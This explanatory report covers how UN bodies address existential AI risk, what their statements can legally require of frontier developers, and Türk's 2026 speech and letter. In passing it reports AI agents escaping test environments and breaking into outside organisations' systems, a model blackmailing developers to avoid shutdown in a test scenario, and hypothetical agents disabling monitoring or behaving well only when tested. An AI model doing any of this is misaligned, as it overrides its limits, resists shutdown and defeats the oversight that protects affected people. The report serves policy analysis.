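# What intergovernmental bodies say about existential risk from AI, and what they ask of developers

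## Kinds of international statement and what can bind a company

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. In 2026 the UN human rights chief, the UN Secretary-General, a UN scientific panel and a special summit in Barbados warned that advanced AI could do catastrophic or existential harm. Much of what they asked for concerns a handful of developers. In this report, a developer is a company that trains a frontier model, not one that only builds on or uses such a model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time.

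The speakers belong to, or work for, intergovernmental bodies, which are organisations whose members are states. None of them can simply order a company to do something. A developer's obligations after one of their statements depend on the speaker's powers, the form of the statement, and above all whether a state has made it law.

### Existential and catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm short of extinction, and laws often set a threshold for it in deaths or damage. An engineered pandemic is a common example, and a September 2025 open letter calling for limits on AI lists it first among the dangers, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe on almost any definition, but about eight billion people would survive.

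An existential disaster is one from which nobody recovers. The usual AI example starts with loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it, and ends with everyone dead. The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* reports that an employee of Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, said publicly in September 2026 that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. Whether a risk is existential depends on its outcome, so the same cause can be existential in one case and not in another. A pathogen, for example, would be an existential risk if nobody survived it.

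Courts can award compensation after a catastrophe, and legislators can tighten the law, but neither would exist after human extinction. To help prevent extinction, a rule that only punishes harm already done has to work by deterring people beforehand.

Officials often use "existential" more loosely. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote in September 2026 of existential risks "to every aspect of our lives", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He had used the word in a speech a week earlier without specifying the risks, and his spokeswoman then named disruption of critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to Farge's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. Such disruption would at worst be catastrophic rather than existential, unless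 it led to something people could not recover from.

### Who can speak at the UN, and with what authority

The Secretary-General is the UN's chief administrative officer under the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation. The General Assembly appoints him on the Security Council's recommendation. Under Article 100 he may not take instructions from any government, which gives his warnings some independence but also means they commit no government to anything. His main political power, under Article 99, is to bring to the Security Council any matter that in his opinion threatens international peace and security. The Council then decides what to do.

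The UN General Assembly created the post of High Commissioner for Human Rights in December 1993, with a resolution published as *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994). The Secretary-General chooses the High Commissioner, with the Assembly's approval, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. The holder has "principal responsibility" for the UN's human rights work, under the Secretary-General's direction. The resolution lists the tasks of an advocate and adviser, such as promoting rights, making recommendations to UN bodies, helping states that ask for help and keeping up a dialogue with governments. The holder must also respect the sovereignty and domestic jurisdiction of states. The list includes no power to give orders to states, and it does not mention companies. A High Commissioner may still write to a company, but the letter's influence depends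 only on the standing of the office and the strength of its reasons.

The United Nations Charter has no article on expert panels, but the General Assembly may start studies under Article 13 and set up the subsidiary organs it needs under Article 22. A panel's authority is scientific and comes from the evidence and its members' reputations. A government can reject a panel's finding without breaking any rule, although it may find the rejection awkward to justify.

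Every UN member state has one vote in the General Assembly. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost anything and make recommendations to member states or the Security Council. A recommendation on peace and security needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and most other questions need a simple majority. The Assembly can make some binding decisions about the UN itself, such as how much each member pays into the budget, but on AI it can only make recommendations, however large the majority. Lawyers call most of its resolutions soft law, meaning international texts that guide conduct but are not legally binding. Soft law can still matter later because the people who draft treaties and statutes often borrow its wording.

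The Security Council can bind states, because under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter member states agree to accept and carry out its decisions. Except on procedural matters, a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting against. Before it can impose measures, the Council has to find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then require states to cut economic relations or communications and, as a last resort, authorise force. A decision obliging all states to stop the training of certain AI models is therefore legally conceivable but politically unlikely. According to Global Issues, Türk sees companies in China and the United States at the forefront of the technology. Both countries hold permanent seats, so either could veto a measure against its own industry. A Council meeting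 that only discusses AI, without adopting a decision, binds nobody.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. Signature usually comes first and is a weaker step. Delegates signed the United Nations Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, but Article 110 required each signatory to ratify it by its own constitutional process. The Charter came into force only when the five permanent members of the Security Council and a majority of the other signatories had done so. A government that announces it has signed an agreement about AI may not have signed a treaty, and if it has, it may not have ratified it.

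### Why international law reaches companies through states

All of these powers are directed at states. Companies have no vote in the Assembly and do not ratify treaties. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter also keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", which ordinarily include the regulation of companies. The Security Council's enforcement measures are an exception. In practice, the UN also has no means of supervising a firm comparable to a state's legislature, inspectors, courts and register of companies.

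Suppose a treaty requires developers to report serious incidents, and a state ratifies it. The state's parliament then usually has to write the duty into national law and name an authority that receives the reports and can impose a fine. A developer in that state faces consequences for not reporting only after this is done. If the state never ratifies the treaty, or ratifies it but passes no law, the state may face criticism or even be in breach, but the developer can carry on as before. States that host no developers also have some influence because they can set conditions for selling in their own markets, as the European Union does with its AI Act.

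Even a binding treaty may not apply to private companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, has produced a convention on AI that covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. The UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) criticises the convention for letting each state decide how far, if at all, to apply the measures to other private actors.

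According to the commentary in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), human rights law does not generally require a state to regulate what its companies do in other countries, but does not generally forbid it either, provided that the state has a recognised basis for jurisdiction. A frontier model trained in one country can do damage in any other, so a good deal depends on whether the developer's home state chooses to regulate its conduct abroad.

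### The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights

The Guiding Principles are the UN's main text on what companies owe to the people they affect. John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on business and human rights, wrote the 31 principles and their commentary. The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, endorsed them in June 2011. Ruggie had proposed the word "endorse", which the Council had never before used for a text that governments had not negotiated themselves. He later recalled that "verbs in UN resolutions matter for legitimacy purposes" (quoted in Backer, 2024). The endorsement gave the principles political standing, but they have no signatories.

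The principles apply to every state and every company, whatever its size or sector. The 2025 UN Human Rights Council report by the UN's working group on business and human rights confirms that they cover all stages in the life of an AI system. The report deals with organisations that buy and use AI, mostly "narrow" systems built for particular tasks, so it contains little detail for frontier developers. Türk takes a similar view of the principles, telling the news site Axios that technology firms should already be making their products comply with them, according to the Benton Institute's *"Extremely concerned": UN official warns Silicon Valley execs of AI dangers*.

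Ruggie built the text on three pillars, one of which is the state's duty to protect people against human rights abuse by others, including companies. The United Nations commentary describes this duty as a standard of conduct, so a state does not automatically break international law when a company's AI system harms people. It may break the law if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress the abuse. States have wide discretion over those steps, though the commentary recommends a "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures, with regular checks for gaps in the law. A government with no law on AI incidents could therefore argue that its existing rules on computer crime and product liability are enough, and no fixed test would settle the argument.

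The pillar that concerns developers directly is the company's responsibility to respect human rights. Developers should avoid infringing people's rights and should address harm in which they are involved. This responsibility goes beyond compliance with local law and exists whether or not the local government meets its own obligations. What a developer should do depends on its connection to the harm. If its AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention) breaks into a hospital's computers during a test, the developer has caused the harm and should stop it. If a customer uses the finished model to pick out protesters for arrest, the developer may have contributed to the abuse, or may only be linked to it through its product. If it is only linked, it should use whatever leverage it has over the customer and, if that fails, consider ending the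 relationship.

The remaining pillar is access to remedy. States must make sure that people harmed by companies can go to a court or another complaints body, and companies should themselves run or join complaints procedures. Remedies can include an apology, compensation, a fine, an injunction or a guarantee that the harm will not recur. The United Nations commentary lists obstacles to remedy, including the cost of a lawsuit and corporate structures that let a parent company avoid responsibility.

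A company meets its responsibility mainly through human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which it identifies, prevents, reduces and accounts for its effects on human rights. It begins with a public policy commitment, approved at the top of the company. In the United Nations principles the process then has four parts:

1. Assess the actual and possible effects on people. The company should start as early as it can, and repeat the assessment before major decisions such as a product launch. It should draw on human rights expertise and consult the people who might suffer. Ordinary corporate risk management looks at risks to the company, and that is not sufficient here.
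2. Act on the findings. Somebody at the right level has to be responsible, with a budget and the power to change decisions. For a developer this could mean that a bad test result can actually delay a release.
3. Track whether the action worked, with suitable indicators and with feedback from outside the company as well as inside.
4. Communicate. A company whose operations carry risks of severe harm should report formally, in enough detail for outsiders to judge its response.

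If the process shows that the company has caused or contributed to harm, the company should help put it right. If the company cannot do everything at once, Principle 24 says it should first address the most severe effects and those that would become impossible to remedy if it waited.

That last rule fits existential risk well, since extinction is the extreme case of a harm without remedy. Other parts fit badly. The assessment is meant to identify specific effects on specific people in a specific setting, whereas existential risk is a small chance of a disaster for everyone. A developer also cannot consult all of humanity, although the United Nations commentary allows for independent experts where consultation is impossible. And there is no figure for how much risk is too much, so two developers could follow the same process in good faith, estimate the same probability of disaster, and reach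 opposite decisions about whether to go on training.

The process is also weak on outside checks. According to the commentary, independent verification (a check of the company's claims by a party it does not control) "can strengthen" a report, but a company may publish without it.

### Why the responsibility is not a legal duty

The United Nations principles deliberately use different verbs for states and companies. States "must" protect people against abuse and "must" take steps to provide a remedy, because international law already obliges them to do both, while companies "should" respect human rights. In the introduction, Ruggie ruled out reading the text as "creating new international law obligations", and in the commentary to Principle 12 he separated the corporate responsibility from legal liability, which national law largely defines. A company that ignores the principles may lose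 customers, investors or staff, but no authority can fine it for breaching Principle 11.

Judges in several countries, including Colombia, Thailand, Brazil, the United States and the United Kingdom, have ruled that a company may have to answer for abuses connected with its business. Türk pointed this out in a speech covered by UN News (2025), which described respect for human rights as "increasingly backed by legal obligations". That describes the trend fairly, but it doesn't turn the principles into law. Such rulings get their legal force from the countries concerned, and a developer elsewhere may face nothing similar. According to UN Bahrain, Türk also supports the continuing negotiations toward a legally binding instrument, which would be much less necessary if the principles already bound companies.

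Even where no law requires due diligence, a company facing a lawsuit can use records of its due diligence to show that it took reasonable care. The United Nations commentary warns companies not to assume that this will clear them of liability.

### Appeal, pledge and legal duty

An international statement can leave a company with an appeal, a pledge or a legal duty. An appeal is a request from an official or body that the company has no obligation to follow. A pledge is a commitment that the company has signed but can break without legal penalty. A legal duty is something that a law in force requires the company to do, and an authority can penalize the company for failing to do it.

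The wording of a request does not reliably show which of these kinds it is. A speech that says companies "must" act is still an appeal. A solemn joint declaration may be a pledge, but if only governments signed it, it is an appeal as far as companies are concerned. A statute imposes no duty until it takes effect, even if a parliament has already passed it. A pledge has a practical advantage over an appeal because critics can hold the company to its own words.

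Five questions bring out the content of a statement as well as its force:

1. Who is the addressee?
2. What is the risk?
3. What act does the speaker ask for?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows a breach?

The sentence "developers should ensure their systems are safe" is invented, but it is of a familiar type. It addresses developers without naming a company or defining the term, so a firm that adapts someone else's model could say it means others. It states no risk, so "safe" could mean that a chatbot won't give rude answers or that a system won't cause human extinction. "Ensure" sounds strict, but the sentence sets no test, threshold or deadline, so a company that ran one evaluation and a company that stopped training altogether could both claim to have complied. Nobody checks compliance, so each developer judges itself. A breach has no consequences and would be hard to establish.

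This sentence is an appeal when it comes from a UN official. If ten companies signed it, it would be a pledge, but just as vague. If a parliament enacted it with a fine attached, it would be a legal duty, and a judge would have to work out what "safe" means. A developer can therefore learn more about what is being asked of it from a precise appeal than from a vague statute.

A stricter version, also invented, would require a developer to give the national regulator its test results on loss of control before releasing a model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. The regulator could repeat the tests and fine a developer that withholds results. All five questions now have an answer, but the rule would still not cover a model that escapes control inside the company before anyone has decided to release it.

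## The UN human rights chief's speech and letter of September 2026

On 7 September 2026, UN human rights chief Volker Türk warned the Human Rights Council about advanced AI. One of his two examples was the escape of a model during testing, before any decision to release it. He promised to write to AI companies, and on 14 September he sent an open letter to them and to governments. Neither the speech nor the letter is binding, but the letter sets out in some detail what Türk wants and from whom.

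### The speech to the Human Rights Council

Türk's speech opened the Council's 63rd session, and he spent most of the half-hour on wars, repression and discrimination. It was his first wide-ranging address there since July, when he won a new four-year term despite opposition from Russia and the United States, as Farge reported. The United States hosts several of the leading developers, so it is one of the governments that would have to act on his requests.

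In the passage on AI in *HRC63*, Türk (2026) complained that everyone acknowledges the need for governance but little happens, and that delay benefits only the technology companies and their owners. He said that "a handful of men" have almost unlimited power over AI. He acknowledged some progress, including the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, and South Korea's steps on AI governance. He said he shared the worry of "industry insiders" that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He gave two examples of AI he considered "too powerful": a system that breaks out of its test environment, and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off.

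Türk called for "cast-iron guarantees" on safety and security. He said companies should take the steps within their control to reduce risks now (Raja, 2026, *Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat, warns rights chief*). At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to agree on red lines, meaning uses, behaviours or capabilities of AI that they would rule out. He also called for independent verification and much stronger collaboration on security within the industry.

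The UN's transcript of Türk's remarks contains no AI company's name, and Gizmodo also noted that he named no company or executive. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) incorrectly says that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The mistake may come from background that reporters added, since Euronews (2026) followed his words with a reminder that Anthropic, Meta and others had reported incidents with agents during testing.

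His examples are still easy to recognise. Gizmodo linked the escape to OpenAI's agents, which had broken into the servers of the software platform Hugging Face in July, and added that Anthropic's model Claude had got into the systems of three other organisations. It traced the blackmail to research that Anthropic published in 2025. That research tested 16 models, and the blackmail took place in a fictional scenario designed to pressure them. The escapes affected real organisations, so they are much better evidence of a present danger than the blackmail.

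The diagnosis "too powerful" is also debatable. An agent can escape a badly built test environment without being especially capable, and better controls may hold a far more capable agent. An escape proves only that the developer's controls were too weak for the system it was testing. The developer could respond with stronger controls or a less capable model, and in the letter Türk mostly asked for stronger controls.

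### The letter to states and developers

Türk titled the letter "To protect human rights now and into the future, we must govern AI urgently". This account of it relies on reports by news agencies and UN News, which quote different parts, sometimes in translation. The fullest is a report by the Indian agency ANI, published in The Tribune as *At a watershed moment for AI*. The table lists his requests in the speech and the letter. "Host states" are the few countries where the leading frontier companies are based.

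| What Türk asked for | Of whom | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen existing controls at once, including automated monitoring of how models behave | Frontier companies | Letter |
| Share effective safeguards and the lessons of safety incidents, and collaborate on security | Frontier companies | Speech and letter |
| Agree on safety standards, apply them across the sector and keep improving them | Frontier companies | Letter |
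| Build those standards into human rights due diligence, with independent monitoring | Frontier companies | Letter |
| Limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe | Frontier companies | Letter |
| Make continuing human rights due diligence mandatory | Host states | Letter |
| Have independent experts verify what agents can do, with access to models, documents and test environments | Host states | Letter; in general terms in the speech |
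| Require companies to report serious incidents in testing and using agents | Host states | Letter |
| Let an independent body investigate such incidents immediately, with full access | Host states | Letter |
| Align national rules to avoid a "race to the bottom" | Host states, chiefly China and the United States | Letter |
| Deny AI systems legal personality and keep identifiable humans responsible for agents | States | Letter |
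| Agree on red lines | Host states and states in the supply chain | Speech |
| Chart a path for governing frontier models, based on human rights law | All states and companies | Letter |

Türk starts with the companies because he thinks they have both the responsibility and the ability to reduce risks immediately. He called their own rules an "urgently needed first step" that was "nowhere near sufficient". According to Global Issues, he was referring to voluntary self-regulation, and Insider.gr's *Έκκληση για επείγουσα δράση απέναντι σε «πρωτοφανείς κινδύνους» που εγείρει η AI* uses the same term in Greek. The Tribune uses "co-regulation", which normally means rules that industry and government write together. Türk probably means rules that companies adopt without waiting for a law, since he contrasts this first step with action by states. He welcomed a proposal along these lines that Anthropic's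 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published two days earlier.

The request about recursive self-improvement would affect developers' daily work more than any other. The term means using AI systems to build more capable ones, which then help to build the next. Türk wants companies to limit this as a precaution, without waiting for proof that it is dangerous. But the reports of the letter contain no definition. An engineer who asks a chatbot to find a bug in training code is already using AI to develop AI, and so is a company that lets agents design and run most of its experiments. A limit that covered the engineer would be very hard to enforce, while one that covered only fully automated research might not restrict anything companies were doing at the time. It is also unclear from the reports who would decide that the safety research was complete.

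Two of the checks Türk requests sound alike. He wants companies to subject their standards to what The Tribune calls "internal independent monitoring". A safety team that reports to the board might fit that description, but the company would still pay the team and could dissolve it. He wants host states to provide verification by technically competent outsiders who can see the models and the test environments. Only the second is independent verification in the usual sense, and it depends on a state creating it.

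Reports of Türk's September letter mention no power to block the release of an AI model. Even if a verifier found a dangerous capability, the developer could still release the model unless the host state had passed a law against it. At the July 2026 Geneva dialogue, according to a United Nations transcript, Türk compared AI with medicines, which go through 10 to 15 years of trials, regulatory review and market authorisation. A drug regulator can refuse that authorisation. Türk asks states to hold companies accountable but, as far as the reports go, suggests no penalty.

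Türk also wrote that host states have "a particular obligation" to make these companies act responsibly. A host state clearly has a legal duty to protect people on its own territory, but it is much less clear that the United States or China owes the same protection to people in Peru. His claim is easier to defend if he means a moral or practical obligation, because the American authorities can send an inspector to a laboratory in California and Peru cannot.

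If an AI agent could be a legal person, as a company is, a developer might argue that the agent was liable for the damage it had done. The agent would have no money to pay compensation, and nobody could usefully punish it. Keeping responsibility with identifiable humans prevents developers from avoiding liability in this way.

### What Türk means by "existential"

In his speech on 7 September, Türk spoke of an "existential" risk to humanity and attributed the worry to people in the industry. People in the industry often mean extinction when they speak of such a risk. Amnesty International's *Companies must act now to ensure responsible development of artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes a May 2023 statement in which more than 350 AI professionals, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the "risk of extinction" from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The most natural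 reading is therefore that Türk used "existential" in its strict sense. A day after the speech, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Türk sent his letter during the debate that followed.

In the letter, he used the term more broadly, describing existential risks to "every aspect of our lives". His examples mostly concern failures of AI agents that can do complex work with little or no supervision. According to Insider.gr, he warned that entire populations could lose drinking water, heating and financial services. He also mentioned breakdowns in communications, unstable infrastructure and damage to democratic institutions.

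Suppose an AI agent shut down the electricity grid of a northern country in January. Water pumps and boilers would stop, card payments would fail, and people would begin to die within days. Neighbouring countries could still send generators and engineers, and most people would survive and could rebuild. This would be a catastrophe, but an existential one only if the failure spread across the world and prevented repair.

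Weapons of mass destruction come closer to the strict definition, though the reports differ on what Türk wrote about them. According to Insider.gr, he said that AI was eroding the safeguards against the *ανάπτυξη* of such weapons, which can mean either their development or their deployment. Mesazhi's *Shefi i OKB-së për të Drejtat e Njeriut thirrje për veprime*, an Albanian version of a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, refers to safeguards against their "use". Perhaps the English word was "deployment", which would explain both translations. The difference matters because the remedies differ. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse to help someone develop a pathogen, and test whether it does, but it is mainly up to armed forces to keep AI from hurrying commanders into using weapons they already have. Türk's preceding remark, that AI is speeding up armed conflict, fits deployment better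 than development.

An escape from a test is a different kind of example because it may do little harm. It bears on existential risk because a developer that cannot contain an agent in a test may not be able to stop a more capable one elsewhere. Türk also wrote that the world is "on the cusp of irreversible change". A change can be irreversible without being existential. Printing also changed societies irreversibly, and nobody considers it a disaster.

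The letter is mainly a warning about catastrophes, with human extinction as the extreme case. Global Issues reports that Türk wants AI safety to mean more than preventing AI from destroying humanity, so he evidently has that outcome in mind too.

His emphasis had changed quickly. In a UN News interview at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he named inequity, bias and discrimination as the biggest human rights risk of AI's rapid expansion. He also warned that developers who lack a deep understanding of social and ethical principles could create a "Frankenstein's monster", but he blamed their ignorance of ethics, not the capability of their models. Three months earlier, at a UN forum on business, his concern was the misuse of generative AI where checks are missing, according to UN News' *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge* (2025). His predecessor,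 Michelle Bachelet, had warned in 2021 of "even catastrophic" effects from AI used without regard for human rights, as UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021) reported. All of these warnings were about what people would do with AI. By September 2026, Türk was also worried about what AI agents might do without instruction. The July incidents, which his spokeswoman cited after the speech, probably explain much of the change.

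### Red lines and the end-2026 deadline

Türk presented red lines as the minimum that states should agree on, but he did not list any or set a date. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published on 22 September 2025 at the start of the UN General Assembly's annual session, had already done both. The Star counted more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, they included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba.

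The signatories asked governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. Their examples of red lines, as reported by CoinGeek, include social scoring, mass surveillance, and the uncontrolled release of offensive cyber agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The campaign's website argued that such limits are feasible because some companies already apply red lines in their own safety frameworks. But a company can rewrite its own framework, and the signatories wanted binding rules. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* noted that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Amodei had each supported an earlier safety appeal but not this one.

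Türk spoke less than four months before the signatories' deadline, and The Next Web noted that there was no agreement at the time. Reports of the letter he sent a week later do not mention red lines. The closest proposal they describe is the limit on recursive self-improvement, which he addressed to companies and presented as temporary.

A ban on a use of AI, such as social scoring, is easier to enforce than some other red lines because it applies to something that a government or company decides to do, and an inspector can look for evidence of it. Bachelet called for a ban of this kind in 2021, on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. In his September speech, Türk likewise supported an urgent ban on weapons that can take lives without human involvement. The Next Web observed that the European Union's AI Act also bans uses rather than capabilities.

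His examples of AI that is "too powerful" suggest a ban on behaviours, such as escaping a test. But the developer does not choose the behaviour and may learn of it only afterwards. If such a red line had been in force in July 2026, at least two companies would have crossed it by accident. States would then have had to decide whether to fine them, stop the tests or withdraw the models. A workable rule would probably apply earlier, to something the developer controls. For example, it could forbid tests of certain cyber skills on a system with any internet connection.

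Türk included states in the supply chain, presumably because frontier training depends on a few of them. For example, companies in Taiwan make most advanced chips, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them. A government that can't regulate a developer in California could still restrict exports of equipment the developer needs. But this would also limit its own industry's sales, and Türk did not suggest how to share that cost.

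### Whether due diligence can deal with the risk of extinction

In the letter, Türk says companies should carry out human rights due diligence now and host states should make it compulsory. His office had also covered due diligence in a report on digital technologies published on 18 June 2026. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026) summarises the report as an analysis of states' obligations to people at every stage of an AI system's life, with due diligence as the foundational concept. The report recommends independent risk assessments, cooperation across borders and a "smart mix" of measures.

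The UN's working group on business and human rights had reached related conclusions a year earlier in its report on organisations that buy and use AI. It found that states were increasingly moving from voluntary guidelines to binding legislation, according to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*. Türk's request for compulsory due diligence fits this trend. In July 2026 his office and BSR, which advises companies on sustainability, launched a project on building due diligence into the design of AI products, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Developers were therefore being asked to do due diligence while people were still working out what it should involve for their products.

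The case for applying human rights law to extinction begins with the right to life, which Türk listed as under threat and which Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in a 2018 commentary that a state's duty to protect life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies, and that a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. When developers' employees publicly predict that AI may kill everyone, a host government will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. It can still argue that the prediction is too speculative to make the threat reasonably foreseeable. Of the two main host states, the United States is bound by the covenant because it has ratified it, while China has only signed it.

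The UN's Guiding Principles also support the case, because under them, companies should address the most severe and irreversible effects first. Even a low probability of extinction means great expected harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average.

But a rule that ranks harms by severity alone would put extinction first, however unlikely it was. A developer could then spend its whole safety budget on a one-in-a-billion scenario while its recruitment software rejected disabled applicants every day. To avoid this, the developer needs at least a rough estimate of the probability of extinction, and experts disagree enormously about it. The Anthropic employee who put it above 10 per cent within a decade was giving a personal judgement, and there is no record of past extinctions to test that judgement against.

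Another objection is that extinction has no identifiable victims for a developer to consult, though this difficulty can be overstated. The operators of a chemical factory can assess the danger an explosion poses to all their neighbours without knowing which of them would die. But they have evidence from earlier explosions about how they happen and how far the damage reaches, and an AI developer has no comparable evidence.

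A more serious problem is that extinction could not be remedied. A company that overlooks an ordinary risk can compensate its victims and learn from the case. With extinction, everything would depend on prevention, so the people checking the company would have to judge the risk correctly beforehand.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by looking for warning signs. If an agent tries to switch off its monitoring software in 2 of 1,000 test runs, the developer does not need to know the probability of extinction to treat this as a serious finding. It can delay the release, change the training, repeat the test and publish the results, which is ordinary due diligence. The incident reports and outside checks on agents' capabilities that Türk requests would produce this type of information. The method fails if a capable agent behaves well only because it recognises the test.

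Due diligence also leaves the developer to decide whether to go ahead once the figure has fallen from 2 in 1,000 to 2 in a million. The Guiding Principles set no threshold for acceptable risk, and Türk doesn't propose one. On recursive self-improvement he relies on precaution instead, and asks companies to hold back until the research is complete. Due diligence can therefore require a developer to look for the danger, prioritize it and act on what it finds, but the decision to stop needs a separate rule, which would have to come from a state or an agreement between states.

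### The objection that extinction distracts from present harms

Many human rights organisations distrust talk of existential risk from AI. Amnesty International responded to the 2023 extinction statement by pointing out that some of the people warning about the end of civilisation were building the technology themselves and had the power to make it beneficial. It directed them to human rights due diligence, the same tool Türk recommends. *UN Global Digital Compact*, by the digital rights group Access Now, describes the growing influence of organisations focused on "existential" risks as a threat to governance based on human rights. It associates them with effective altruism, a movement with billionaire backers that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. In Just Security, campaigners who had worked to prohibit technologies such as facial recognition wrote that they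 wanted to reclaim the debate on AI safety for social justice and human rights.

They worry about where attention goes, as well as about the facts. A parliamentary committee that uses its few sessions to discuss extinction may never get to a bill on welfare algorithms. Companies may also be more comfortable discussing a distant catastrophe than a fault in a product they sell today.

Türk replied that governments have to deal with both. "AI harms are not hypothetical", he wrote, according to The Tribune, and he cited discrimination, the loss of privacy, disinformation, and automated services that leave marginalised people further behind. He argued that safety has to include protecting people and communities as well as making the product reliable. In the speech he had also raised AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment.

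This answers the charge that he has forgotten present harms, but his specific requests are less balanced. The outside verification, incident reports and investigations all concern agents' capabilities, so they would not help a woman who loses her benefits because of a faulty scoring program. Compulsory due diligence might help her, if the law covered the agency that used the program as well as the company that built it. Of all his requests, this one would arguably change the most for people already affected by AI, so how much they benefit depends heavily on whether states treat it as seriously as the requests about agents.

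More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. This goes much further than Türk, who asked companies to limit one method of development but did not ask them to stop.

### Reactions to the letter

The news reports of the letter include no direct answer from any company or government. Several describe reactions to Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, and these reactions are easy to mistake for reactions to Türk. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei, according to Global Issues, but his proposal was not a plan for the legal duties that Türk wants.

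The two main host governments were also responding to Amodei. Donald Trump and other Republicans publicly opposed a slowdown on 13 September, the day before Türk sent his letter. In China, the state newspaper Global Times dismissed Amodei's essay as a tactic to preserve American technological superiority, while the foreign ministry called for cooperation instead of confrontation, according to Newsbeast's *Προειδοποίηση για πρωτοφανείς κινδύνους από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη για τον άνθρωπο*. The ministry's position is compatible with Türk's request that the two countries align their rules. Trump's opposition makes an American limit on recursive self-improvement unlikely, but it does not rule out a duty to report incidents.

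Türk suggested that states take up the matter in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which next meets in May 2027. That is eight months after his letter and more than four months after the deadline in the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

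## The preliminary report of the UN scientific panel on AI

In September 2026, Volker Türk attributed the fear of existential risk to people in the AI industry, but the UN already had its own scientists working on the subject. On 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel warns that AI's capabilities are growing faster than the methods for managing its risks, and that this gap may lead to "catastrophic outcomes". The report does not use the word "existential", and the Panel is not allowed to tell governments or companies what to do.

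### Members and mandate

The UN General Assembly established the Panel in 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The resolution provides for 40 members who serve for three years in their personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The members must analyse existing research and publish one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also publish short briefs on particular topics.

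The resolution also limits the Panel to non-military matters, so its members leave out autonomous weapons and treat the military side of chemical and biological misuse as outside their mandate. The report therefore does not cover every way AI could kill very large numbers of people.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025, but in February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's 40 nominees. The Secretary-General had chosen them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves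 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She also told the UN not to try to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, though the Panel cannot regulate anything. The opposition still matters because American companies develop many of the models that the Panel assesses, and the US government could help or hinder the Panel's access to them. Two Americans nevertheless serve on the Panel, as do two Chinese members.

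The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Their terms run until February 2029, but the General Assembly may decide on the Panel's future at its session opening in September 2027.

### How fast capabilities are growing

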